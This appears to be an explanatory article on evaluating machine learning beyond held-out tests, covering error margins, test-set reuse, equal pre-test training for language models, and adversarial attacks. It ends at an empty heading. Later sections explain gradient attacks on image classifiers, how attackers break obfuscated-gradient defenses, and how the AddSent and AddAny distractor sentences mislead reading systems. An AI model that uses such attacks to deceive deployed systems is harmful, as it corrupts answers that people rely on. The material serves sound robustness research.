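# Evaluating machine learning beyond train-test splits: adversarial robustness, interactive tasks and tasks without a single correct answer

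## What a held-out test measures

Machine learning builds computer systems from examples instead of hand-written rules. Researchers mostly evaluate these systems with a held-out test. They set some examples aside, train the system on the rest, and count how many of the unseen examples it gets right. A benchmark is a shared test on which many groups score their systems, using the same tasks and the same scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls benchmarks the field's "dominant methodology" for evaluating models. In MNIST, one of the best-known benchmarks, systems identify handwritten digits, and current methods get about 99.87% of them right.

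Held-out testing works well for digit recognition. It works less well for tasks where someone picks inputs to make the system fail, where the system's own words change what a person says next, or where there are many good answers. Knowing what a held-out score estimates makes it easier to see why researchers have built different tests for these tasks.

### The procedure

Potts's Stanford lecture slides *Adversarial testing* (2020) break the standard evaluation into five steps. Here they are for an invented case in which a bank wants software to send each customer message to the right department.

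1. Collect data from a single source, say 50,000 messages from last year's inbox. Staff mark each message with the correct department, and that mark is the reference answer.
2. Split the messages at random into a training set of 40,000 and a test set of 10,000, and put the test set away.
3. Develop the system on the training set.
4. Once all development is over, run the system on the test set and count the correct answers.
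5. Report the result as an estimate of how well the system will handle new messages.

A held-out test set helps reveal whether a system has only memorized its training data. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal (2024) gives the example of a system that locates tumors in brain scans. A flexible enough system can memorize where the tumor lies in every training scan, score perfectly on those scans, and fail completely on the next patient. A random split does not always reveal memorization, because near-copies of training examples can land in the test set. For a system that gives cooking instructions, Gal suggests training and testing on different cuisines.

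With language models, it is hard to know whether the test examples are new, because these models train on huge crawls of the web. Moritz Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that evaluators neither know nor control what data a model was trained on. A worse model may therefore score higher because its training prepared it better for the test.

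### How precise the score is

The share of correct answers in step 4 is the system's average-case accuracy, with every test example counting equally. Call it Â. It estimates a quantity that nobody can observe directly: the probability A that the system correctly answers a fresh example from the same source. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two are likely to be. For n test examples and a margin of error ε,

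P( |Â − A| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 examples that is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. The bank's score is therefore accurate to within 1.4 percentage points, however the system works.

The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) solves the formula for n and finds that a one-point margin at 99% confidence takes 26,492 examples. Hoeffding's bound is a little cautious. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses a normal approximation instead and gets a one-point margin from 10,000 examples at 95% confidence. It adds that many popular test sets are about this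 size and that thousands of papers a year present improvements of a point or less as important.

Many recent benchmarks are far smaller, because expert questions are expensive to write and check. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several, including FrontierMath, with around 300 research-level mathematics problems, and the AIME competition, with 15. Hoeffding's margin is about 8 points for 300 questions and about 35 points for 15.

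Researchers who report error bars usually compute them from the central limit theorem, which treats the average of a large sample as normally distributed. This method is unreliable on small tests. If a model answers all 15 questions correctly, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, as though its accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which remained reliable on small tests.

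This arithmetic assumes that the test examples are independent draws from the source. Ten questions about one passage are not independent, since a model that misreads the passage will probably miss several of them. The arithmetic also assumes that the developers fixed the system before testing it, and repeated use of one test set breaks that assumption. The margin covers only chance variation in which examples were drawn, not differences between last year's inbox and next year's.

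### What disappears in the average

Suppose that 95% of the bank's messages use ordinary wording and 5% use unusual wording, such as dialect or heavy misspelling. System A gets 99% of the ordinary messages right and 20% of the unusual ones. On a test set of 10,000 messages, that is 9,405 correct answers out of 9,500 and 100 out of 500, or 9,505 in total. The bank therefore reports 95% accuracy, even though the system sends 80% of the unusual messages to the wrong department.

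Someone who separately scored the 500 unusual messages in the test set would see the 20%, with a margin of about 6 points. But they would first have to suspect that wording matters, and then mark which messages are unusual.

System B gets 96% of the ordinary messages right and 76% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is also 95%, so the two systems would tie on a leaderboard.

| | System A | System B |
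| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary wording | 99% | 96% |
| Unusual wording | 20% | 76% |
| Average-case accuracy (5% unusual) | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy if 30% of messages are unusual | 75% | 90% |
| Worst-case accuracy, either wording permitted | 19–20% | 72–76% |

The last row uses a different measure. Worst-case accuracy is the share of examples that a system answers correctly under every permitted alteration of the input. For a system f, test inputs xᵢ and reference answers yᵢ,

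W = (1/n) · Σᵢ min { 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] : x′ in T(xᵢ) }

T(xᵢ) is the set of the original input and all its permitted alterations, which are changes that don't affect the correct answer. The bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an example scores 0 if the model fails on any input in T(xᵢ). W can never exceed the average-case accuracy on the same examples.

Suppose anyone can rewrite the bank's messages from ordinary into unusual wording or back, and the systems' accuracy on each wording stays the same. Worst-case accuracy counts a message as correct only if the system handles both versions. System A handles the unusual version of 20% of messages and fails on the ordinary version of 1%, so its worst-case accuracy is between 19% and 20%, compared with 95% on the held-out test.

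Two wordings are easy to check, but there are usually too many permitted alterations to try them all, so evaluators have to search for the damaging ones. Gal points out that in safety testing, such a search shows only that a system is at least this bad, because a more determined attacker could always find something worse. The worst-case accuracy found by a search is therefore an upper bound on W, the true worst-case accuracy. W also depends heavily on T, the set of permitted alterations. If T is too small, W is little different from average accuracy, and if T is too large, some alterations will change the right answer.

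The right measure depends largely on who picks the inputs. When nobody is choosing messages to make the model fail, failures on 5% of them matter roughly in proportion to their number, unless they are unusually harmful or fall on the same people each time. Last year's failure rate is irrelevant if the messages come from someone who gains from the failures.

### Three assumptions behind the score

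A held-out score predicts performance in use only if future inputs resemble the test set, those inputs do not depend on what the system does, and one reference answer is enough to judge whether an output is correct.

**Future inputs resemble the test set.** A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. At the bank, a new mobile app might bring in younger customers who write differently, and the share of unusual messages might rise from 5% to 30%. System A's accuracy would then fall to 75%, even though the system had not changed. A University of British Columbia lecture gives the example of a diary of meals and allergic reactions. The entries are not independent, because what a person ate yesterday can make them ill today, and they do not all come from one distribution, because eating habits drift over time. *AI Researcher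 Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) describes a research project on distribution shift run by Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. According to the project's proposal, shifts can come from changes in user preferences or sensors that stop working, and the resulting failures are often silent. The project proposed training a system to do well on whichever distribution in a chosen family is hardest for it, a goal between the average and the worst case. If the family consists of every possible mix of ordinary and unusual messages, System A's accuracy on the hardest mix is 20%.

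Hardt partly defends benchmarks in his essay. He writes that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, but that the ranking of models often does, at least for the image classifiers of the 2010s. That ranking may be enough for a bank that only wants to know which of two products is better, but not for one that wants to know how many messages a product will misroute.

**Inputs do not depend on what the system does.** In a held-out test every input exists before the system runs. In an interactive task the system's output changes what comes next: if the bank's software starts to answer customers and misreads a request, the next message is a complaint about the misreading, and no stored inbox contains it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) writes this kind of process as

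Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, Uₜ, Wₜ)

where X is the state of the world, U the system's action and W chance. (This f describes how the world changes and has nothing to do with the classifier above.) A fixed test set leaves out the effect of U. Errors can also build up in a way that single-answer scores do not reveal. A system that gets each turn right 95% of the time, independently, completes a ten-turn conversation without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Real conversations may go worse than that, if one error leads to another, or better, if the customer notices and corrects it.

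**In a held-out test, an output is correct if it matches one reference answer.** This is reasonable for choosing a department, although two clerks may disagree even there. Once the bank asks for a written reply, thousands of replies are acceptable, and a good one can score badly because it differs from the stored text. The same problem occurs outside writing. Gal helped to run a competition in which software outlined brain tumors on scans, and the organizers kept finding that their scoring rule did not measure what they wanted. A system might outline every tumor perfectly and also mark one speck of healthy tissue on the far side of the brain. The speck counts as an error against the reference answer but would not change the surgeon's plan.

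### Where the critique took shape

Objections to reference answers in language research are older than today's language models. Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, argued that a system that matches expert labels has only reproduced what certain annotators, given their training and limited time, would have written on a certain dataset. He proposed dividing the evaluation among researchers with opposed roles. One selects real sentences that show some phenomenon, and another alters each sentence to produce a corrupted version. A third receives each pair in random order and says which version is fake. The score is the share of pairs the third researcher gets right, and random guessing would get about half right.

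Nobody has to label the sentences in this game, because the second player knows which one is fake. The hard part is corrupting the sentence well. Copying it unchanged would hold every opponent to 50% accuracy, and a random string of letters would fool nobody, so Smith defined a good corrupter as one who fools current systems, but not all of them equally. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. Its score is still an average over sentences, and Potts makes the same complaint about later adversarial tests, which change where the examples come from but keep accuracy as the measure. Smith also reported a colleague's worry that the competition might not produce better models of language, and conceded that researchers could end up pursuing the score for its own sake.

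Liang combined the objections into a question about what a learning system should have to achieve. In an interview with the AI company Imbue (2024), he recalled suspecting in those years that systems at the top of the leaderboards "would just fall apart" in real life. In *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, a workshop slide deck, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016) state the standard requirement as low expected error on the test distribution and ask whether that is enough. (The title slide is dated 5 January 2016, but the program in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists the talk a year later.) Their example is a system that errs on 1% of instances. An adversary deliberately looks for that 1%. A software agent that picks whatever action its model rates highest may also reach those instances, presumably because the actions the model overrates are the ones that rank highest.

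The slides describe two other requirements. The first is selective prediction, in which a system must either answer correctly or reply "don't know". Many models can fit the same training data perfectly, and the system should answer only where all of them agree. Checking them all is slow, so the method picks two at random and abstains when they differ. Liang and colleagues tried it on GeoQuery, a set of questions about United States geography, with 800 examples for training and 280 for testing. The guarantee of never being wrong holds only if some model in the family under consideration makes no errors, which is a strong assumption. Abstaining also makes a system less useful, and accuracy on the answered questions does not measure this, since a system that always replies "don't know" is never wrong. Still, selective prediction responds to Liang's complaint, reported by Kumar, that average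 accuracy gives people little to act on: "what is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" For example, someone who asks how many painkillers to take is better off with no answer than with a wrong one.

The other requirement is to estimate a model's error rate from unlabeled inputs, so that its operators might notice when accuracy drops in use. This works if each input offers three views of the same thing that are independent of one another given the correct answer. The error is probably low when the three views agree and high when they disagree. The slides end with the question of whether the assumptions can be weakened.

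Later in 2017, Liang gave an invited talk, *Learning with Adversaries and Collaborators*, at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. In the abstract, Liang (2017) called the standard setting both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because systems that do well in it remain vulnerable to attack, including image classifiers and reading systems that a distracting sentence can mislead. Liang explains only briefly why it is too strong, but probably means that it makes a system learn from examples chosen without regard to what it has understood so far, whereas a person who wants it to succeed will adapt. Liang's evidence was a system that began with no language and learned a simple one from its user.

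## Rebuilding ImageNet's test set and checking Kaggle's rankings

The margin of error on a held-out score assumes that developers finish a system before they test it. But researchers put popular test sets online, and thousands of groups adjust their models based on earlier scores. According to standard statistical theory, years of this could have made the scores meaningless. Two studies from 2019 checked whether it had, and they are among the best evidence for held-out testing.

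### Why reuse should spoil a test set

Each model tried on a test set is another hypothesis checked against the same data, and with enough tries one of them will score well by luck. The damage is small if researchers fix all their models in advance. For k such models, Hoeffding's inequality becomes

P( |Âⱼ − Aⱼ| > ε for at least one model j ) ≤ 2k · exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 test examples, the 95% margin of error is 1.4 points for a single model and about 2.5 points if it must hold for 10,000 models at once.

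The inequality does not apply when later models depend on earlier scores. As an online note called *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions* explains, a model built from past scores is no longer independent of the test set. For example, someone who knows nothing about the subject could submit 10,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set would score close to 50%. This person then keeps the sets that scored above 50%, reverses every answer in those that scored below, and submits the majority vote on each question. Each set is now right slightly more than half the time on this particular test, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final submission scores about 79%, but would get only 50% on new questions.

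The same thing happens in ordinary statistics, where it is called Freedman's paradox. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of a model that explains blood pressure from hundreds of dietary variables. An analyst who picks the foods that happen to correlate with blood pressure and then fits a model to them on the same data can get a convincing result even if no food has any effect.

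### New test sets from the old recipe

The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets are among the most reused in machine learning. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone, according to Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr images uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Crowd workers viewed the images in grids of 48 and selected those that belonged to a given class, following instructions modeled on the original ones. At least ten workers judged each image, and the final set had 10,000 images. For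 CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original, and two graduate students on the team did the labeling that paid students had done for the original.

They then ran a decade's worth of models on the new images. Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. By a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses, the best ImageNet model lost about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely changed, as these ImageNet results show:

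| Model | Original test set | New test set | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance cannot explain the drop, since the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point. The remaining explanations are overfitting to the old test set or some difference between the old and new images.

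Overfitting should hurt later models most, because their developers had more old scores to learn from. Part of their lead would then disappear on new images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that gained 10 points on the old ImageNet test therefore gained about 11 on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain on the new test was about 17 points. The researchers acknowledge that this does not rule out every kind of overfitting, since reusing the old test sets could have inflated all the scores by roughly the same amount.

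Their evidence for a difference in the images comes from two more ImageNet test sets, which they made from the same pool of Flickr photographs. In the main set, an average of 73% of workers had agreed that an image belonged to its class, and accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test. Models scored 3 points lower than on the original when average agreement was 85%, and 2 points higher when it was 93%. The labels were correct in all three sets. The level of agreement, which most researchers would consider a detail, therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the range across all the convolutional networks (the main type of image model at the time) developed after AlexNet.

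This shows that small differences in selection can cause a drop of the observed size, but it doesn't show which difference caused this one. Agreement on the original images averaged 71%, slightly less than on the main new set, so by that measure the new images should have been slightly easier. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) also found that selection matters. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on images chosen by their captions alone. They conclude that ImageNet's pictures are unusually stereotypical examples of their classes.

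Recht and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of how accuracy can fall while the order stays the same. Suppose each system has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Harder images mean a larger μ. If the fraction in the brackets falls by 0.34 for every system, the formula turns PNASNet's 82.9% into 73% and AlexNet's 56.5% into 43%, which is close to what the researchers measured. The weaker system loses more points, and nobody changes places. The researchers offer this as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Real images could also be hard for some systems and easy for others, in which case the order would change.

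### Public and private scores on Kaggle

A rebuilt test set always leaves some doubt about whether the new images match the old ones. Kaggle, a competition site, avoids this problem because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which part each belongs to. They see only their public score during the competition, and the private score decides the winner. If they have overfitted to the public part, their private scores will be lower than their public ones.

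Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private test scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly within 2 percentage points and was negative about as often as positive. The five with larger gaps had unusual test sets. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and another drew all its examples from seven people.

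The researchers did find signs of mild overfitting. In several of the most popular competitions, the gaps were larger than chance would produce under an idealized model, especially among the top 10% of submissions. The gaps were only about one point, though, even though two of these competitions had each received more than 24,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test examples to guard against overfitting.

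The Kaggle study compared scores and deliberately left out changes in rank. When many contestants are within a fraction of a point of one another, chance alone can reorder them. The results are therefore better evidence that a reused test set still gives accurate scores than that it identifies the best entry in a close competition.

Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why so much test set reuse did so little harm. One is that researchers mostly build on models that clearly beat the previous record and ignore small differences, so they learn little about the individual test examples. The Ladder, an algorithm for running competition leaderboards, deliberately limits feedback in a similar way. The other is that people submit answers from trained models, which resemble one another and make many of the same mistakes, rather than 10,000 sets of random answers. The evidence does not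 favor either reason, and neither would protect a test against someone who set out to exploit it.

### A dataset designed to be unlike ImageNet

After Recht and colleagues tested whether rankings hold on nearly identical data, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested them on data as different as they could make it. Their dataset matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 examples of each, but shares none of its classes. They took the images from a huge web crawl and matched them to classes by caption, with no human labeling, so many labels are wrong. The images in the two datasets look so different that a classifier could identify which dataset an image came from 97% of the time.

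Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known model designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new data. They fixed the tuning rules beforehand, because someone who knows the expected order can easily keep adjusting a model until it ranks where expected. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and their relative improvements over AlexNet were almost the same. If the field had spent the 2010s competing on this messy dataset instead, it would probably have recognized the same advances.

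Hardt concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". For image classifiers, the evidence for this is strong when the models' scores are far apart, but weaker among the best models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, and *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models with corrected labels. The old and new scores rose together among the weaker half of the models but were less closely related among the best. Some of the best models agreed with the corrected labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Among these models, a higher score on the original labels may partly reflect better imitation of the original labelers' mistakes.

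### What changed with models trained on the web

Most of the image classifiers compared on ImageNet were trained on the same training set, but language models are trained on different collections of web text, which are often undisclosed. This can distort a comparison between language models in two ways.

The better-known problem is contamination, when test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data. Developers can look for copies in their own data, but outsiders usually cannot. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

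A model can also get better at a test by practicing the same kind of task, without seeing any test questions. Developers often train models this way deliberately, and it is not cheating. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains on roughly the top 10%. But if one developer does this and another does not, we can no longer tell from the scores which has the better model.

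Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect on 56 language models using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) every model on the same large set of practice questions, and the newer models' lead disappeared. Models trained with more computation still scored higher.

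The newer models probably led because they had become better at multiple choice, not because of contamination. On two other tests, they had a large advantage when the questions came with lettered options, but none when the researchers checked which answer each model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the same question. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats.

Unequal practice also changes rankings. After the adjustment, models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. Hardt writes in his essay that when many tests are combined into one ranking, adding weak models can also change the order of the strongest.

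### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose making this adjustment a routine part of testing. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried it with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before the adjustment and 88% after it.

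This agreement seems to reflect something the models already had before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For models without instruction training, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning closely matched their benchmark rankings afterward.

The result depends on which practice questions the evaluator chooses, and many benchmarks come with none. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on the source. Their own method needs only one question with a known answer, which the model practices on first. The model then answers each test question many times, and the training rewards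 answers that match its most common answer to that question.

Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned to reason better. Those versions' reported scores were about 27 points higher on average, but nearly all of that lead disappeared after equal preparation. One version, trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, stayed ahead. Practicing on the test questions, even without the answers, could defeat the purpose of a held-out test, so Wang and Heckel repeated the procedure with half of the questions and tested the models on the other half. The scores were nearly the same.

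Equal preparation shows which model would be best after further training. Someone who will use a model without further training needs to know how well it performs now, including any benefit from extra practice. In July 2025 Zhang and colleagues recommended their method as a default part of benchmarking, but in the 2026 version of their paper they describe it as a complement to direct testing. The method is also hard to apply to the strongest commercial models. Zhang and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and they note that some companies do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models.

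## Altered images and distracting sentences

The image classifiers that kept their ranking on new test sets have a weakness that new photographs do not reveal. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of CIFAR-10's test images right. If someone is allowed to change each image by an amount that most people would not notice, it gets none of them right. Reading systems have a related problem, although the changes that mislead them are easy to see.

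### Small changes to images

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The most common rule lets an attacker change each number by at most 8. Such changes are hardly visible, but the attacker can move every number in whichever direction does the most damage. If a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights are of similar size, these small changes can move the total as far as switching 96 of the numbers from 0 to 255.

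Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, which grows as a model with parameters θ gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. The attacker looks for the change δ with the largest loss:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the image

Here ε is the largest permitted change, not a margin of error. The fast gradient sign method finds an approximate solution in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

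The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each number, whether raising it would increase the loss. The method then raises or lowers every number by the full ε. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit.

Developers can also train a model against such attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defense as two halves of one problem, in which the developer picks the parameters that keep the attacker's best result as low as possible:

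min over θ of the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the attack alters each batch of training images, and the model learns from the altered versions. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a standard set of attacks on defended models. Its CIFAR-10 results include these:

| Model | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 method | 87.1% | 44.0% |
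| Best defended model (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |

On unaltered images, the best defended model is nearly as accurate as the ordinary model in the table, but that ordinary model is old. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so robustness still reduces accuracy by about six points.

The accuracy figures for attacked images are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might find more failures. Some defenses look strong only because they disrupt the standard attacks. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value before the model classifies the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to choose which changes to make. The damaging changes still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by calculating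 the gradient as if there were no rounding.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two other ways to disrupt the gradient. A defense can add randomness, so the gradient differs each time, or pass the image through so many repeated steps that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted. None had a mathematical guarantee, and all were designed to withstand an attacker who knows the model. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on disrupted gradients. Attacks tailored to each defense reduced six to about 0% accuracy and partly broke the seventh.

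Attacks tailored to a model's defense still change results. The second-place model on RobustBench scored 75.3% under the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but 73.1% when evaluators used an attack that took its defense into account.

### Adding a sentence to a reading test

A small enough change to the pixels never changes what a picture shows, but one new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, therefore added a sentence to the original text and left the rest unchanged.

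Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. A strong system of the time, an ensemble of several trained BiDAF models, answered correctly. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

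SQuAD scores each answer by F1, which combines precision and recall to give partial credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the system's answer.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "John Elway" and the system outputs "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. The overall score is the average across questions, usually written out of 100. The best system at the time scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so by this measure machines were close to human performance.

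Jia and Liang define an adversary A as a function that takes a paragraph p, a question q and its answer a, sometimes together with the system f, and returns an altered example. If v is the F1 score of the system's answer, then adversarial accuracy is

Adv(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ v( A(pᵢ, qᵢ, aᵢ, f), f )

This number is meaningful only if the stored answer stays valid and the altered example stays close to the original. The answer is valid if a person who reads the altered paragraph would still judge it correct. For images, ε measures closeness exactly. Jia and Liang have no such measure for text. They keep the question and the whole paragraph, and add one sentence at the end of the paragraph because a new sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the person it refers to.

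Jia and Liang's adversaries try only a small part of the possible sentences, so these scores are upper bounds too.

### How AddSent, AddOneSent and AddAny work

AddSent, the main adversary, generates a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else. Jia and Liang illustrate its steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to replace, it leaves the example unchanged.
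2. **Invent an answer.** The program assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types and looks up a fake answer of the same type. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. **Combine them in a statement.** About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Let people correct it.** Five crowd workers each edit the sentence. Three more remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

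AddSent then tries each remaining version on the system and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. AddOneSent picks one of the versions at random, so it needs no access to the system.

AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions one at a time. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps whichever one lowers the system's expected F1 the most. This can take thousands of queries for one example, and it requires access to the probability the system gives to each possible answer. The result is gibberish containing many words from the question. A variant, AddCommon, uses only common words.

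The method works only if the added sentences are not true answers, so Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which AddSent had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. One sentence could count as an answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical errors. They also checked 100 AddAny cases and found no conflict with the correct answer.

### Scores for systems and people

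Jia and Liang developed their adversaries on four systems: the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve published systems they had not used during development. Every score comes from the same 1,000 questions.

| Average F1 | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddAny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sixteen systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | not run |
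| Four development systems | 75.7 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 6.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | not run |

AddSent cut the sixteen systems' average score by more than half, and none scored above 47. AddAny reduced the four development systems' scores to nearly zero. Even AddCommon, which doesn't deliberately use words from the question, reduced their average to 46.1.

People also appear to lose about 13 points under AddSent, but most of that loss comes from how the test picks its examples. For each question, AddSent takes the worst result among up to five altered paragraphs, and a different group of three workers answered each one. People make occasional mistakes on any paragraph. If each group gets 7% of questions wrong through carelessness alone, and the mistakes are independent, at least one of five groups will be wrong on about 30% of questions, even if all five read the same unaltered text.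 A system that gives the same answer every time it reads the same text would not lose accuracy this way.

AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it shows each question with a single altered paragraph. On it, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29. When AddSent made a system fail, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the figure was 27.3%, which suggests that most of their mistakes had nothing to do with the added sentence.

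The ranking of the systems also changed, whereas rankings on rebuilt image test sets were stable. The SEDT ensemble ranked second on the original questions with a score of 80.1, almost 11 points ahead of the Dynamic Chunk Reader. Under AddSent it scored 35.0, almost 3 points behind the Dynamic Chunk Reader. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader rose from fourth and seventh to the top two places. Jia and Liang suggest that Mnemonic Reader was better at connecting distant parts of a paragraph, and so at finding all the evidence for the correct answer.

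The pattern of failures suggests that the systems relied heavily on matching words. The BiDAF ensemble was more often correct despite the distractor when the question shared an exact phrase with the original paragraph. A four-word match occurred in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. It also did better on short questions. A distractor made by replacing one word barely resembles a short question but still shares most of its words with a long one.

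AddAny's very low scores depend on fitting the gibberish to one system. The word sequences that brought the single Match-LSTM model down to 7.6 left the other three systems between 54 and 61. AddSent's sentences transferred much better. Sentences chosen to fool one system were harder for the other systems than randomly chosen sentences were.

These scores don't predict how often a system would fail on normal Wikipedia articles, because those seldom contain a near copy of the reader's question with the details changed. The scores matter if someone with an interest in the answer can edit the text. They also show that a system could score close to people on SQuAD without reliably checking whether a sentence was about the right person, place or year.

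### Oversensitive and overstable systems

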